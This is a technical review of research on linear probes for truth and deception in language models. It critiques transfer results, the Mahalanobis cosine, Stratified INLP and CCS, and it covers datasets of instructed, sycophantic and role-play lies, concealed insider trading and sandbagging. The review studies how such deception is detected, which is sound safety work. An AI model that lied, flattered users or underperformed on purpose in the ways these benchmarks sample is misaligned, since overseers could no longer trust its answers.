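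The outcome of domain-adversarial training depends on the domain classifier. Suppose its only input is the probe's score. In this example, a linear classifier cannot distinguish the domains because the average score is zero in both, so the result is the same as for pooled training. A nonlinear classifier can use the wider spread of scores in the first domain, and a large enough penalty would then drive the cue's weight towards zero. If the domains had different offsets, a linear extractor trained against a linear domain classifier would have to give them the same mean, as Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies. LEACE does this in one step. Like LEACE, adversarial training also removes some of the truth signal when the domains differ in their share of true statements.

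Group DRO and IRM are also harder to use on high-dimensional activations. When each activation has 4,096 entries, a logistic probe with little regularisation can separate a few thousand statements perfectly. Its loss is then nearly zero in every training domain, so group DRO has no poorly fitted domain to improve and IRM has almost no gradient to penalise. The probe therefore needs strong regularisation or far more data.

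Even with unlimited data, none of the three methods can establish that the remaining direction is shared, because a combination of unrelated cues can respond equally strongly in every training domain. If the offsets are removed and the noise is equal in all directions, the combination's scores have the same distribution in every training domain. Its losses are then equal across these domains, its scores need no rescaling, and a domain classifier can't use them to tell the domains apart.

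### SIFT, a detector trained with two of the objectives

A brief search found no truth or lie probe trained with any of the three objectives. The closest case is *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, October 2026), a detector that combines IRM with domain-adversarial training. It is designed to judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from truth because a model can reach a false answer by exactly the steps it writes down, or write a sound argument for a true answer that it took from a hint in the prompt.

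SIFT works on a model's internal states but is very different from a linear probe. It summarises the hidden states at every layer and reasoning step by measuring how far the state moves between layers and between steps, how early it points towards the final answer, and how stable the attention pattern is. A neural network then classifies the sequence. Most of these summaries discard the direction of the activations, so they cannot be used to identify a truth direction.

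Mohammad and colleagues treated each kind of change that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing or translating the reasoning, as a separate training domain. They then measured how often these changes flipped a detector's verdict. SIFT had 64% fewer flips than the best alternative trained once, but over 80% of the instability came from random variation between runs. The part attributable to the changes was 0.074 for SIFT and 0.050 for one of the simpler detectors, so these figures do not support the abstract's claim that SIFT reduces this part. Averaging four runs of an ordinary detector brought its overall score to 0.71. SIFT scored 0.72 but gave no verdict on 51% of the cases.

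Some evidence supports these objectives. Training on three or four models instead of one raised the AUROC on other models to 0.65, and Mohammad and colleagues credit IRM with the largest contribution. Still, they found that invariance training mainly reduced random variation, which averaging over several runs does with less compute. Anyone who tries these objectives on a truth probe should compare the result with an average of several ordinary probes. Mohammad and colleagues also state that the penalties do not guarantee invariance to changes absent from training.

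### Writing styles in Gemma 3

Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used the simplest method, pooling, but varied the style of the text instead of its topic. Kumar trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token of each response in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. He used three deception datasets. In the first, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second consisted of role-play scenarios, and in the third the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief.

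Each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but transfer was poor. These are the results for the 27-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow. But separate regions would give AUROCs near 0.5, and 0.15 and 0.22 are well below that. Scores that low mean the probe has learned something the two datasets share with opposite signs. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on role-play reached 0.85 on contradicted beliefs, which suggests that the relationship between datasets changes from model to model. Kumar also checked whether the probes failed because they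 came from the wrong layer, and found that retraining them at the target dataset's best layer did not help. But this check is hard to interpret, because he gives an average of 0.60 for the original probes, while the six transfer results in the table average 0.42.

He tested the probe trained on instructed lies on answers the models gave in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot. In the largest model, the probe's mean AUROC fell to 0.485. He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest one.

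The rise from 0.485 to 0.983 overstates the benefit of the extra styles, because the two figures come from different layers. The first is from layer 27 and the second from layer 34, because Kumar reselected the layer for this experiment. At layer 34, the probe trained without the extra styles had a mean AUROC of 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. The extra styles therefore added only 0.062, mostly from improvements on sarcastic answers (0.793 to 0.932) and Shakespearean ones (0.902 to 0.999). Most of the recovery came from the change of layer, which undermines Kumar's conclusion that the collapse in the largest model was entirely due to narrow training data.

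The instruction to lie is a larger problem for interpreting these scores. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers given under this instruction contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the largest model, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers almost as well as it did successful lies (AUROC 0.998 versus 1.000). Kumar checked answers only by searching for the expected words, so "World War II" counted as a lie when the expected answer was "WWII". Even so, a probe that tracked the truth of the answer should have done much worse on the failed lies. He accepts that the probe may detect the deceptive prompt, or an intention to deceive, instead of a false answer.

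The extra styles could not have corrected this. Every styled prompt began with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", so the instruction predicted the label perfectly in all eight styles. Training on pirate and robot styles teaches a probe to ignore those styles, but a cue that stays the same across styles is as useful in unseen styles as in familiar ones. A probe can likewise still rely on GPT-4's writing in the data of Liu and colleagues, and on topic cues under EleutherAI's paraphrase penalty.

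To remove such a cue, a researcher must first suspect it and then find examples in which it doesn't match the truth. Kumar's data already contain such examples in the failed lies. If these were labeled as true statements in training, the instruction would no longer predict the label perfectly, and a probe would have to separate them from the successful lies some other way.

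## Comparing truth directions learned from different datasets

If a model has a shared truth vector $t$, the directions that probes learn from separate datasets should share a component. In the additive model, the difference in means from domain $d$ points along $t + f_d$. When the cues $f_d$ are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other, the dot product of these vectors for two domains is $\lVert t\rVert^2$, so the directions are perpendicular only if $t$ is zero. Researchers who have measured these angles disagree about what they imply.

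### Nearly perpendicular probes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. They used seven tasks: general knowledge (NQ and SimpleQA), questions about a supplied text (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer mathematical word problems (GSM8K). Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Phi 4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an earlier layer gave similar results.

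Probes transferred between TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts. AUROC fell a lot for most other combinations, and the biology and mathematics probes were largely isolated. The cosine similarity between probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most pairs. Across pairs of tasks, this similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well a probe did relative to one trained on the target task, explaining 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

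"Orthogonal" is a loose description of these angles. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, and compared which entries of the activation each probe used. The overlap was above 30% between TriviaQA and NQ but below 15% for most pairs of datasets. This is weak evidence of separate representations, because sparse probes are unstable even within one dataset. If several entries carry the same information, the probe may use any of them. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ranked entries by their weight in a sparse probe and found that only 4 of the top 20 were the same in all five training splits of a dataset. The overlap between tasks is therefore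 hard to interpret without also measuring the overlap between two probes for the same task.

In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, with right and wrong answers mixed within each cluster. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the tasks don't share a truth vector, but the clusters reflect the offsets $m_d$, which can be large whether or not they share one.

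Azizian and colleagues' tests on a mixture of tasks are more informative. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more complex classifier, which routed each activation to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. They then looked for the weighted sum of the six probes' directions that best fitted the seventh task. This also did worse than a probe trained on that task without this constraint, so the unconstrained probe used information that the six directions did not contain.

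However, the additive model predicts a shortfall even if $t$ exists, because only a probe trained on the seventh task can use that task's own cue. How far the other probes score above chance is better evidence about $t$ than how far they fall below the best probe. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. That would be true of opposing directions, but directions with a common component would reinforce one another.

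Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report a similar failure with a different kind of input. They trained sparse classifiers on individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, across six domains that included law, finance and computer code. AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains, which is low but still above chance (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.581). The classifiers also had 322,000 to 917,000 neurons to choose from and only 1,000 questions per domain, so they could easily pick up cues specific to one domain.

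In both studies, the probes predict errors in the model's own answers, not the truth of supplied statements. A model may represent its own wrong answer as true, in which case a probe would have to detect uncertainty rather than falsehood. Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe for supplied right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the difference-in-means direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model generated. Error probes may therefore transfer poorly between biology and arithmetic even if the model has a common direction for statements whose truth value it represents correctly.

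### Five types of truth and several kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, so that poor transfer between two domains does not rule out a direction that works in both. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a dataset with five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
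| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" that fits the action described |

Two other datasets contain unusual lies. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured one answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. In the honest control cases, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish the lies from the honest replies by detecting agreement.

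Some of the answers counted as lies may be honest changes of mind. The model deferred to an apparent expert in only 8.5% of cases, and it did so more often when it had been unsure, when deferring is reasonable. The researchers tried to exclude honest changes of mind by keeping either only confident answers or only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Both filters gave similar results.

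The expectation-inverted lies are statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, preceded by the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user then expects falsehoods, true statements count as lies and false ones as honest. The remaining three datasets are existing benchmarks, one each for lying while playing a role, concealing insider trading, and deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging).

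Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. These probes transferred to only some of the three benchmarks, and their AUROC on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies was only about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truth.

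The transfer between truth types is good evidence for a shared feature, although four of the datasets share a surface cue. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true statements in those four, then negated them to produce the false ones, sometimes just by inserting "not", so "not" tends to mark a falsehood. A probe that relied on this cue would do poorly on the ethical dataset, where "This is not wrong" can be a true verdict. The transfer to ethical statements therefore suggests that the cue doesn't fully explain the results.

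The expectation-inverted results depend on how the researchers defined a lie. The probe trained on that dataset has a low AUROC (about 0.28 on the five truth types) because its labels reverse literal truth. Labeling statements by literal truth instead would reverse the direction and give about 0.72. Probes trained on ordinary statements score about 0.55 on the inverted dataset, which is harder to explain. They should score close to 0 if they tracked literal truth, and close to 1 if they tracked what the user expects. Perhaps the instruction to pretend changes how the model represents the statements.

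The probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. But its direction ranks true statements above false ones in the ordinary datasets and below them in the inverted one, so it can't simply represent literal truth. It might represent honesty in a broader sense, or combine several cues.

A small calculation compares joint training with transfer to a new dataset. Suppose $t$ has length 1, datasets A, B and C each have a cue of length 3, and these four vectors are mutually perpendicular. Assume also that there are no offsets and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table gives the AUROC of difference-in-means probes, with $t$ and with $t$ set to zero.

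| Trained on | Tested on | With $t$ | Without $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A and B | B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B | C | 0.73 | 0.50 |

When $t$ is present, the cosine between the directions from A and B is only 0.1, and transfer between them is poor. A probe that used $t$ alone would still reach 0.92 on all three datasets, so low cosines and poor transfer do not rule out a useful common direction. We can tell whether $t$ is present only from the tests on datasets left out of training.

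### A cosine weighted by the data

The ordinary cosine can also be low because it treats all dimensions equally. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, activations have 8,192 entries, but their variation is concentrated in fewer than 200 dimensions. Activations barely change along the other dimensions, so a probe's weights there have almost no effect on its scores. Two probes can have very different weights in those dimensions, which lowers their cosine, and still agree on nearly every statement.

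*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the direction of the probe to be transferred, and $w_B$ is the direction of a probe trained on the target dataset. For example, the ordinary cosine between $w_A = (1, 3, 0)$ and $w_B = (1, 0, 3)$ is 0.1. If the first entry of the activations has variance 1, the other two have variance 0.01, and the entries are uncorrelated, then the Mahalanobis cosine is $1/1.09$, or about 0.92.

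On the truth and lie datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the analysis on other layers and two smaller models, and added datasets on gender and general language tasks. They computed the cosine and AUROC on separate halves of the target data. The $R^2$ for the Mahalanobis cosine was above 0.93 in every condition, while the $R^2$ for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

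### Why the weighted cosine predicts transfer

This close fit follows largely from the definition of the Mahalanobis cosine. The numerator, $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$, is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Since probe B is nearly perfect on its own dataset, its scores are a close substitute for the truth labels. The cosine then measures how well probe A's scores track the labels, which is nearly the same thing AUROC measures.

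Ying and colleagues make this precise for a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, in which A's scores follow a normal distribution within each group. Let $s$ be the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

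where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation holds when B is close to the best possible linear probe and separates the groups widely. Both quantities are S-shaped functions of $s$, and their curvatures almost cancel. The last column of the table gives the straight line $0.5 + \cos_\Sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which has the slope that the theory predicts near chance.

| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
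|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The derivation does not involve truth or language models. The relationship also appears for gender classification, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reproduces it in five sets of simulated data with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. So the fit of 0.98 cannot show that truth datasets share a feature. It would be just as close if each dataset had its own cue and some cues happened to overlap.

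A high Mahalanobis cosine for one pair of datasets has a similar limitation, because two probes can agree on a dataset while responding to different features. Marks and Tegmark measured correlations between truth and text probability which imply that a perfect truth probe and a perfect probe for probable text would have a cosine of about 0.85 on affirmative city statements and about −0.63 on negated ones, even though neither direction changes.

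The measure is also of little use for predicting how well a probe will transfer, because it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone with those labels can calculate the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search could supply the target direction, but that method can find a distractor instead of truth. Even with labels, the choice of target probe matters. When Ying and colleagues used a difference-in-means direction for the target, $R^2$ fell to 0.79.

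The weighted cosine undermines one argument for separate representations. A low ordinary cosine may reflect only dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, so Azizian and colleagues cannot infer from low cosines that models represent truth differently in each task. This objection does not apply to their transfer failures, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of cosine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did not test the same seven tasks.

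### Dataset artefacts or kinds of error?

Two datasets may give different truth directions because the model represents two kinds of falsehood differently, or because the datasets differ in format and in how their false answers were produced. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the correct and hallucinated answers supplied by TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The "mean shift" in their title is the difference in means between correct and hallucinated answers, not the offset between datasets.

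They found that this one direction was necessary for detection because AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed it, but this drop was guaranteed. Removing the difference in means gives both classes the same mean, and by Belrose and colleagues' theorem a linear probe then can't tell them apart. The same would happen with any label, whatever mixture of cues distinguished its classes.

Comparing the directions is more informative. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and calculated the difference-in-means direction in each. They then compared the similarity between these two directions with the similarity between directions from different datasets. The table gives absolute values of the ordinary cosine similarity.

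| Model | Two halves of TruthfulQA | Different datasets (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.131 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.849 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.855 | 0.101 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also have the same format, authors and method of writing false answers. Such dataset artefacts would also make the directions learned from the two halves similar, so the comparison is consistent with both explanations. A better test would vary either the type of hallucination or the format while keeping the other fixed.

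In this comparison, a change of topic changes the truth direction much less than a change of dataset does. The two halves of TruthfulQA cover different categories of question, but their directions nearly coincide. Removing only topic-specific variance would therefore help little within TruthfulQA and would leave the larger differences between datasets in place.

The directions learned from different datasets have low similarity, but it is about eight to ten times what random directions would give. If the domain-specific cues were perpendicular and equally long, a cosine of 0.12 would mean that $t$ accounts for about 12% of each direction's squared length. This interpretation requires the cosine to be positive, and absolute values don't show the sign. Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between cosine and transfer, but it is based on six transfer results and only three different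 cosines.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a chat model that follows instructions and answers questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the two by training probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and testing them on sycophantic lies. AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. The directions learned from sycophantic lies and from the other statements were also more similar in the base models.

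The choice of layer probably does not explain this, because the base and chat versions of each model had the same best layer, and the base models did better across layers. The result is less robust in the Qwen models, where the difference appeared only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly. They suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison is weaker evidence for the second claim than the first, because it does not test whether this change makes a model defer to users.

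Even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection. In the additive model, the drop after post-training could mean that the shared part of the sycophancy direction shrank, which would remove some of the common truth signal, or that its domain-specific part grew, which would only obscure that signal.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) favours the second reading. It argues that probes trained on the full residual stream overfit to task-specific variation, which hides a component that sycophancy and lying share. In a Gemma model, probes restricted to a smaller shared subspace transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 when both tasks used the same prompt template but different facts. How much this supports a common feature depends on how the subspace was chosen, because a subspace fitted to both tasks already contains information about the task being tested. The paper also attributes an earlier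 report of limited overlap between sycophancy and truth directions to differences in prompt format. Format could also lower the scores in the Llama experiments, where the sycophancy prompts contain a biography and a multiple-choice question while the other prompts only ask for a fact. But the base and chat models were tested with the same difference in format, so format alone would not explain the gap between them unless post-training made the models more sensitive to it.

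## Splitting domain-general from domain-specific truth directions

A probe trained on one domain mixes any shared truth vector $t$ with that domain's own cue $f_d$. Comparing two such probes measures how similar the mixtures are, but doesn't identify what is in them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses concept erasure to separate the components. Its hypothesis is that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, with some that work in all domains, some in a few, and some in only one.

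In one experiment, the researchers removed directions that worked across domains and looked for truth information in what was left. In the other, they erased truth information in a single domain and checked which transfers between domains still worked.

### Stratified INLP

INLP trains a linear probe, projects out its direction and repeats. When the label is the topic, the directions it finds are waste. In Stratified INLP the label is truth, and the researchers keep the directions. They accept that INLP is not the best eraser, but it gave them several accurate directions at right angles to one another. The procedure works as follows:

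1. Pool the statements from all domains and train a logistic regression to tell true from false. Save its direction, project it out of every activation, and repeat. The researchers call the results domain-general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share information about truth, until little of it is left.
3. Take each domain separately and run INLP on what remains, using only that domain's statements. This gives the domain-specific directions.

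The February 2026 version of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives conflicting counts of the directions removed before step 3:

| Domains pooled | Main text | Caption in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 |
| The three honesty benchmarks | none | 3 |
| Definitional, empirical, fictional and logical truth | 3 | 4 |
| Definitional, empirical and fictional truth | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 22 |

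Another caption mentions only four general directions, and the title of an appendix chart gives a total of 21. According to the main text, the researchers extracted four directions per domain in step 3.

The accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later general directions also did well in every domain. Most of the domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain but had an accuracy close to 0.5 in the others.

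The scores near 0.5 are partly a result of the procedure. The researchers removed shared directions until they had largely exhausted the information common to the domains, so the remaining directions were bound to transfer badly. The scores are also accuracies, not AUROCs, so some of the "specific" directions may transfer better than they seem to and score poorly only because the threshold is misplaced.

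Accuracy in the home domain is more informative, because the procedure does not guarantee that any truth signal survives the first two steps. This accuracy is good evidence for the cues $f_d$. But each type of truth comes from a single dataset, so a cue might reflect the dataset's format rather than the type of truth.

Stratified INLP doesn't by itself improve a truth probe. The domain-specific directions are perpendicular to the general ones, so projecting them out of an activation doesn't change the activation's score along a general direction. Only a probe retrained on the projected activations could benefit.

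### Scoring on the training domains

The researchers found the general directions by training probes on every domain they later used for scoring. They held out no domain, so a direction that sums unrelated cues can also score well.

In the following example, the results depend little on $t$. Suppose ten domains have cues of length 3, all perpendicular to one another and to $t$, with no offsets and noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. We use the difference in means as the probe, remove one general direction, then fit one direction in each domain. The table gives the AUROC when $t$ has length 1 and when it is zero.

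| Direction | Tested on | With $t$ | Without $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, from all ten domains | Each of the ten | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Specific to one domain | The same domain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Specific to one domain | Each of the other nine | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| General, from nine domains | The tenth | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In both cases the procedure finds a direction that works across domains, followed by directions that work only in their own domains. (The 0.33 is below chance because removing the average makes the ten truth vectors sum to zero, so each points slightly against the others.) Only the last row clearly distinguishes the two cases, and it requires a domain not used in step 1.

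Separately trained probes transfer between the five truth types, so these types likely share a common component. The missing test is still needed for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes trained on ordinary statements barely detect these lies, so a direction that also covers them may rely on cues specific to those lies, learned during joint training.

### Many directions from one signal

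Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate features. Fabien Roger faced the same question in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), a post about contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without truth labels. He studied UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

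Following a suggestion from Nora Belrose, Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one that had to be perpendicular to it, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on for 20 rounds. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

He then removed a different direction, the difference in means between true and false statements. After this single projection, both CCS and probes trained with labels had about 50% accuracy.

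At first Roger took the 20 directions to mean that there was more than one truth-like feature. He added that weighted combinations of these probes were often good probes too, so identifying the model's "belief" would take at least 20 bits, rather than the four or five needed to choose one of 20.

Alex Mennen objected in the comments that one signal can produce many accurate directions. Suppose an activation has $n$ entries and each is a copy of the same signal plus a little noise of its own:

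$$a_i = y + \varepsilon_i$$

With 20 entries and noise of standard deviation 0.5, each entry alone classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. The entries are perpendicular directions, so a researcher who removes them one at a time finds 20 accurate probes. The average of all the entries classifies almost every statement correctly, and if the researcher removes that direction first, the remaining directions contain only noise.

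Roger agreed that redundancy depends on the definition. He gave a simpler case, in which every true statement lies at $(1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one at $(-1, \dots, -1)$, so each entry alone is a perfect classifier.

Copies are not the only way to get extra directions. Logistic regression also produces them when it tilts away from interference. Let the activation be

$$a = (y + z,\; z)$$

where $z$ is an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best probe is $w = (1, -1)$, which cancels $z$ and recovers $y$ exactly. But projecting out $w$ leaves the direction $(1, 1)$, along which the score is $y + 2z$, and a new probe is still 84% accurate. INLP would list two truth directions here, although only one entry contains any truth.

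Mennen also explains which direction to remove instead. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between the scores of two probes $u$ and $w$ is $u^\top \Sigma\, w$. Every probe perpendicular to $\Sigma w$ therefore has scores uncorrelated with those of $w$. In the example, $\Sigma w = (1, 0)$, which is also the direction of the difference in means. Removing it leaves only $z$, and accuracy drops to 50%.

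The same reasoning applies to the pooled step of Stratified INLP. If half the statements in each domain are true and the researchers had projected out the pooled difference in means, the remaining truth vectors, weighted by domain size, would have summed to zero. Any direction that scored truths above falsehoods in one domain would then have done the opposite in another, so no second general direction could exist. The five directions they found therefore reflect what logistic regression learns, and they could have found five whether there was one shared feature, several, or none.

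Sampling noise makes this worse. A probe with thousands of weights trained on few statements learns a noisy direction, so projecting out that direction removes only part of the truth signal. Roger found severe overfitting in his CCS probes, whose loss on new statements was sometimes higher than the 0.2 from a constant guess. The probes in Stratified INLP used labels, which helps, but they also used very weak regularisation on activations with 8,192 entries.

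The projection that left linear classifiers unable to predict the label does not show that there is only one truth feature either. One of the researchers who developed CCS replied to Roger that this result suggested there was "just functionally one truth-like feature". Another commenter then simulated data in which two separate entries each helped to predict the label. Projecting out the single direction between the class means made linear classifiers fail there too, as the equal-means theorem of Belrose and colleagues predicts.

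In the same reply, the CCS researcher more usefully suggested checking whether the 20 directions sort statements into the same two groups. If they do, they are equivalent for most purposes. The best test would be on an unfamiliar domain, where copies of one signal should succeed or fail together, but directions that rely on different combinations of cues could sort statements differently.

Averaging the probes would be less informative. A commenter asked whether an ensemble of all 20 would beat the best single probe, since perpendicular probes might make unrelated mistakes. Roger expected little gain, while someone else expected averaging to help on new statements. We could not infer the number of features from a large gain, because averaging also helps in Mennen's example, which has only one.

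Roger also tested randomly initialised, untrained CCS probes. On some easy datasets they were 75% accurate on average, after he chose the better of the two labellings for each probe. The CCS researcher replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors fivefold. Even so, a baseline of 50% makes the later rounds of a procedure like INLP look more impressive than they are. Random directions drawn from the activations that remain after each projection would be a fairer baseline.

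### Erasing truth in one domain at a time

In the other experiment from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the researchers fitted LEACE to the true and false statements of one truth type, which removes what linearly predicts truth in that domain. They then applied the same transformation to the activations from every domain, trained a new probe on each, and tested each probe on every domain.

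AUROC fell to about 0.5 on the erased domain, as LEACE guarantees for the data used to fit it. Probes for the other domains remained nearly perfect on their own domains. Transfer between some pairs of domains was hardly affected, while transfer between others failed completely, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain.

The unchanged within-domain scores are further evidence for domain-specific cues. Truth has only two values, so LEACE deletes a single direction out of 8,192. If all the domain-specific cues were zero, that direction would be $t$ in every domain, and erasing truth in one domain would erase it in all. However, most of the truth types have only about 1,200 statements, too few to fit LEACE precisely, so part of a shared signal could have survived in the other domains.

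To see why some transfers break, write $c_{AB}$ for the cosine between the truth vectors of domains $A$ and $B$. After an orthogonal projection that deletes the truth vector of domain $E$, the cosine becomes

$$c'_{AB} = \frac{c_{AB} - c_{AE}\,c_{BE}}{\sqrt{(1 - c_{AE}^2)(1 - c_{BE}^2)}}.$$

LEACE does the same after whitening, so the formula then applies to the whitened vectors. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have a cosine of 0.9 with $E$, and another domain, $C$, has a cosine of 0.5 with $E$.

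| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after erasing $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Transfer between $A$ and $B$ fails after removing $E$ because nearly everything they had in common was also in $E$. What $A$ and $C$ share outside $E$ survives. A failed transfer therefore helps locate the overlap, which the ordinary table of transfer scores cannot do.

The researchers conclude that truth types have partly overlapping sets of directions. The evidence fits that, but some of the overlap could reflect the word "not" rather than truth, because "not" tends to mark falsehoods in four of the five datasets.

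### The capacity model

To estimate how general the directions are, the researchers fitted a model in which every possible group of domains has its own subspace. For a group $c$, the subspace $V_c$ holds the directions that all the domains in $c$ share and no other domain uses. Its capacity $d_c \geq 0$ stands for its number of dimensions. A probe trained on domain $A$ relies on $V_c$ by an amount $w_{A,c}$, which lies between 0 and $d_c$ if $A$ belongs to the group and is zero otherwise. The model predicts the probe's AUROC on domain $B$, minus 0.5, by adding up its reliance on everything the two domains share:

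$$P(A,B) = \sum_{c\,:\,A,B \in c} w_{A,c}$$

After the erasure of $E$, only groups without $E$ count:

$$P(A,B \mid E) = \sum_{c\,:\,A,B \in c,\; E \notin c} w_{A,c}$$

The researchers fit the capacities and reliances to the measured AUROCs, with a penalty on total capacity. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth together. The group of all domains and the single domains received little. For comparison, the researchers added hypothetical examples of these two extremes to the chart of the results by hand.

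They write that this "mathematically validates" their hypothesis, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, erasing $E$ destroys every subspace that $E$ takes part in, including the one shared by all domains. The probes kept working after each erasure, so under the model their performance must come from subspaces shared by smaller groups of domains. But LEACE removes only one direction, so most of a shared subspace with several dimensions would survive.

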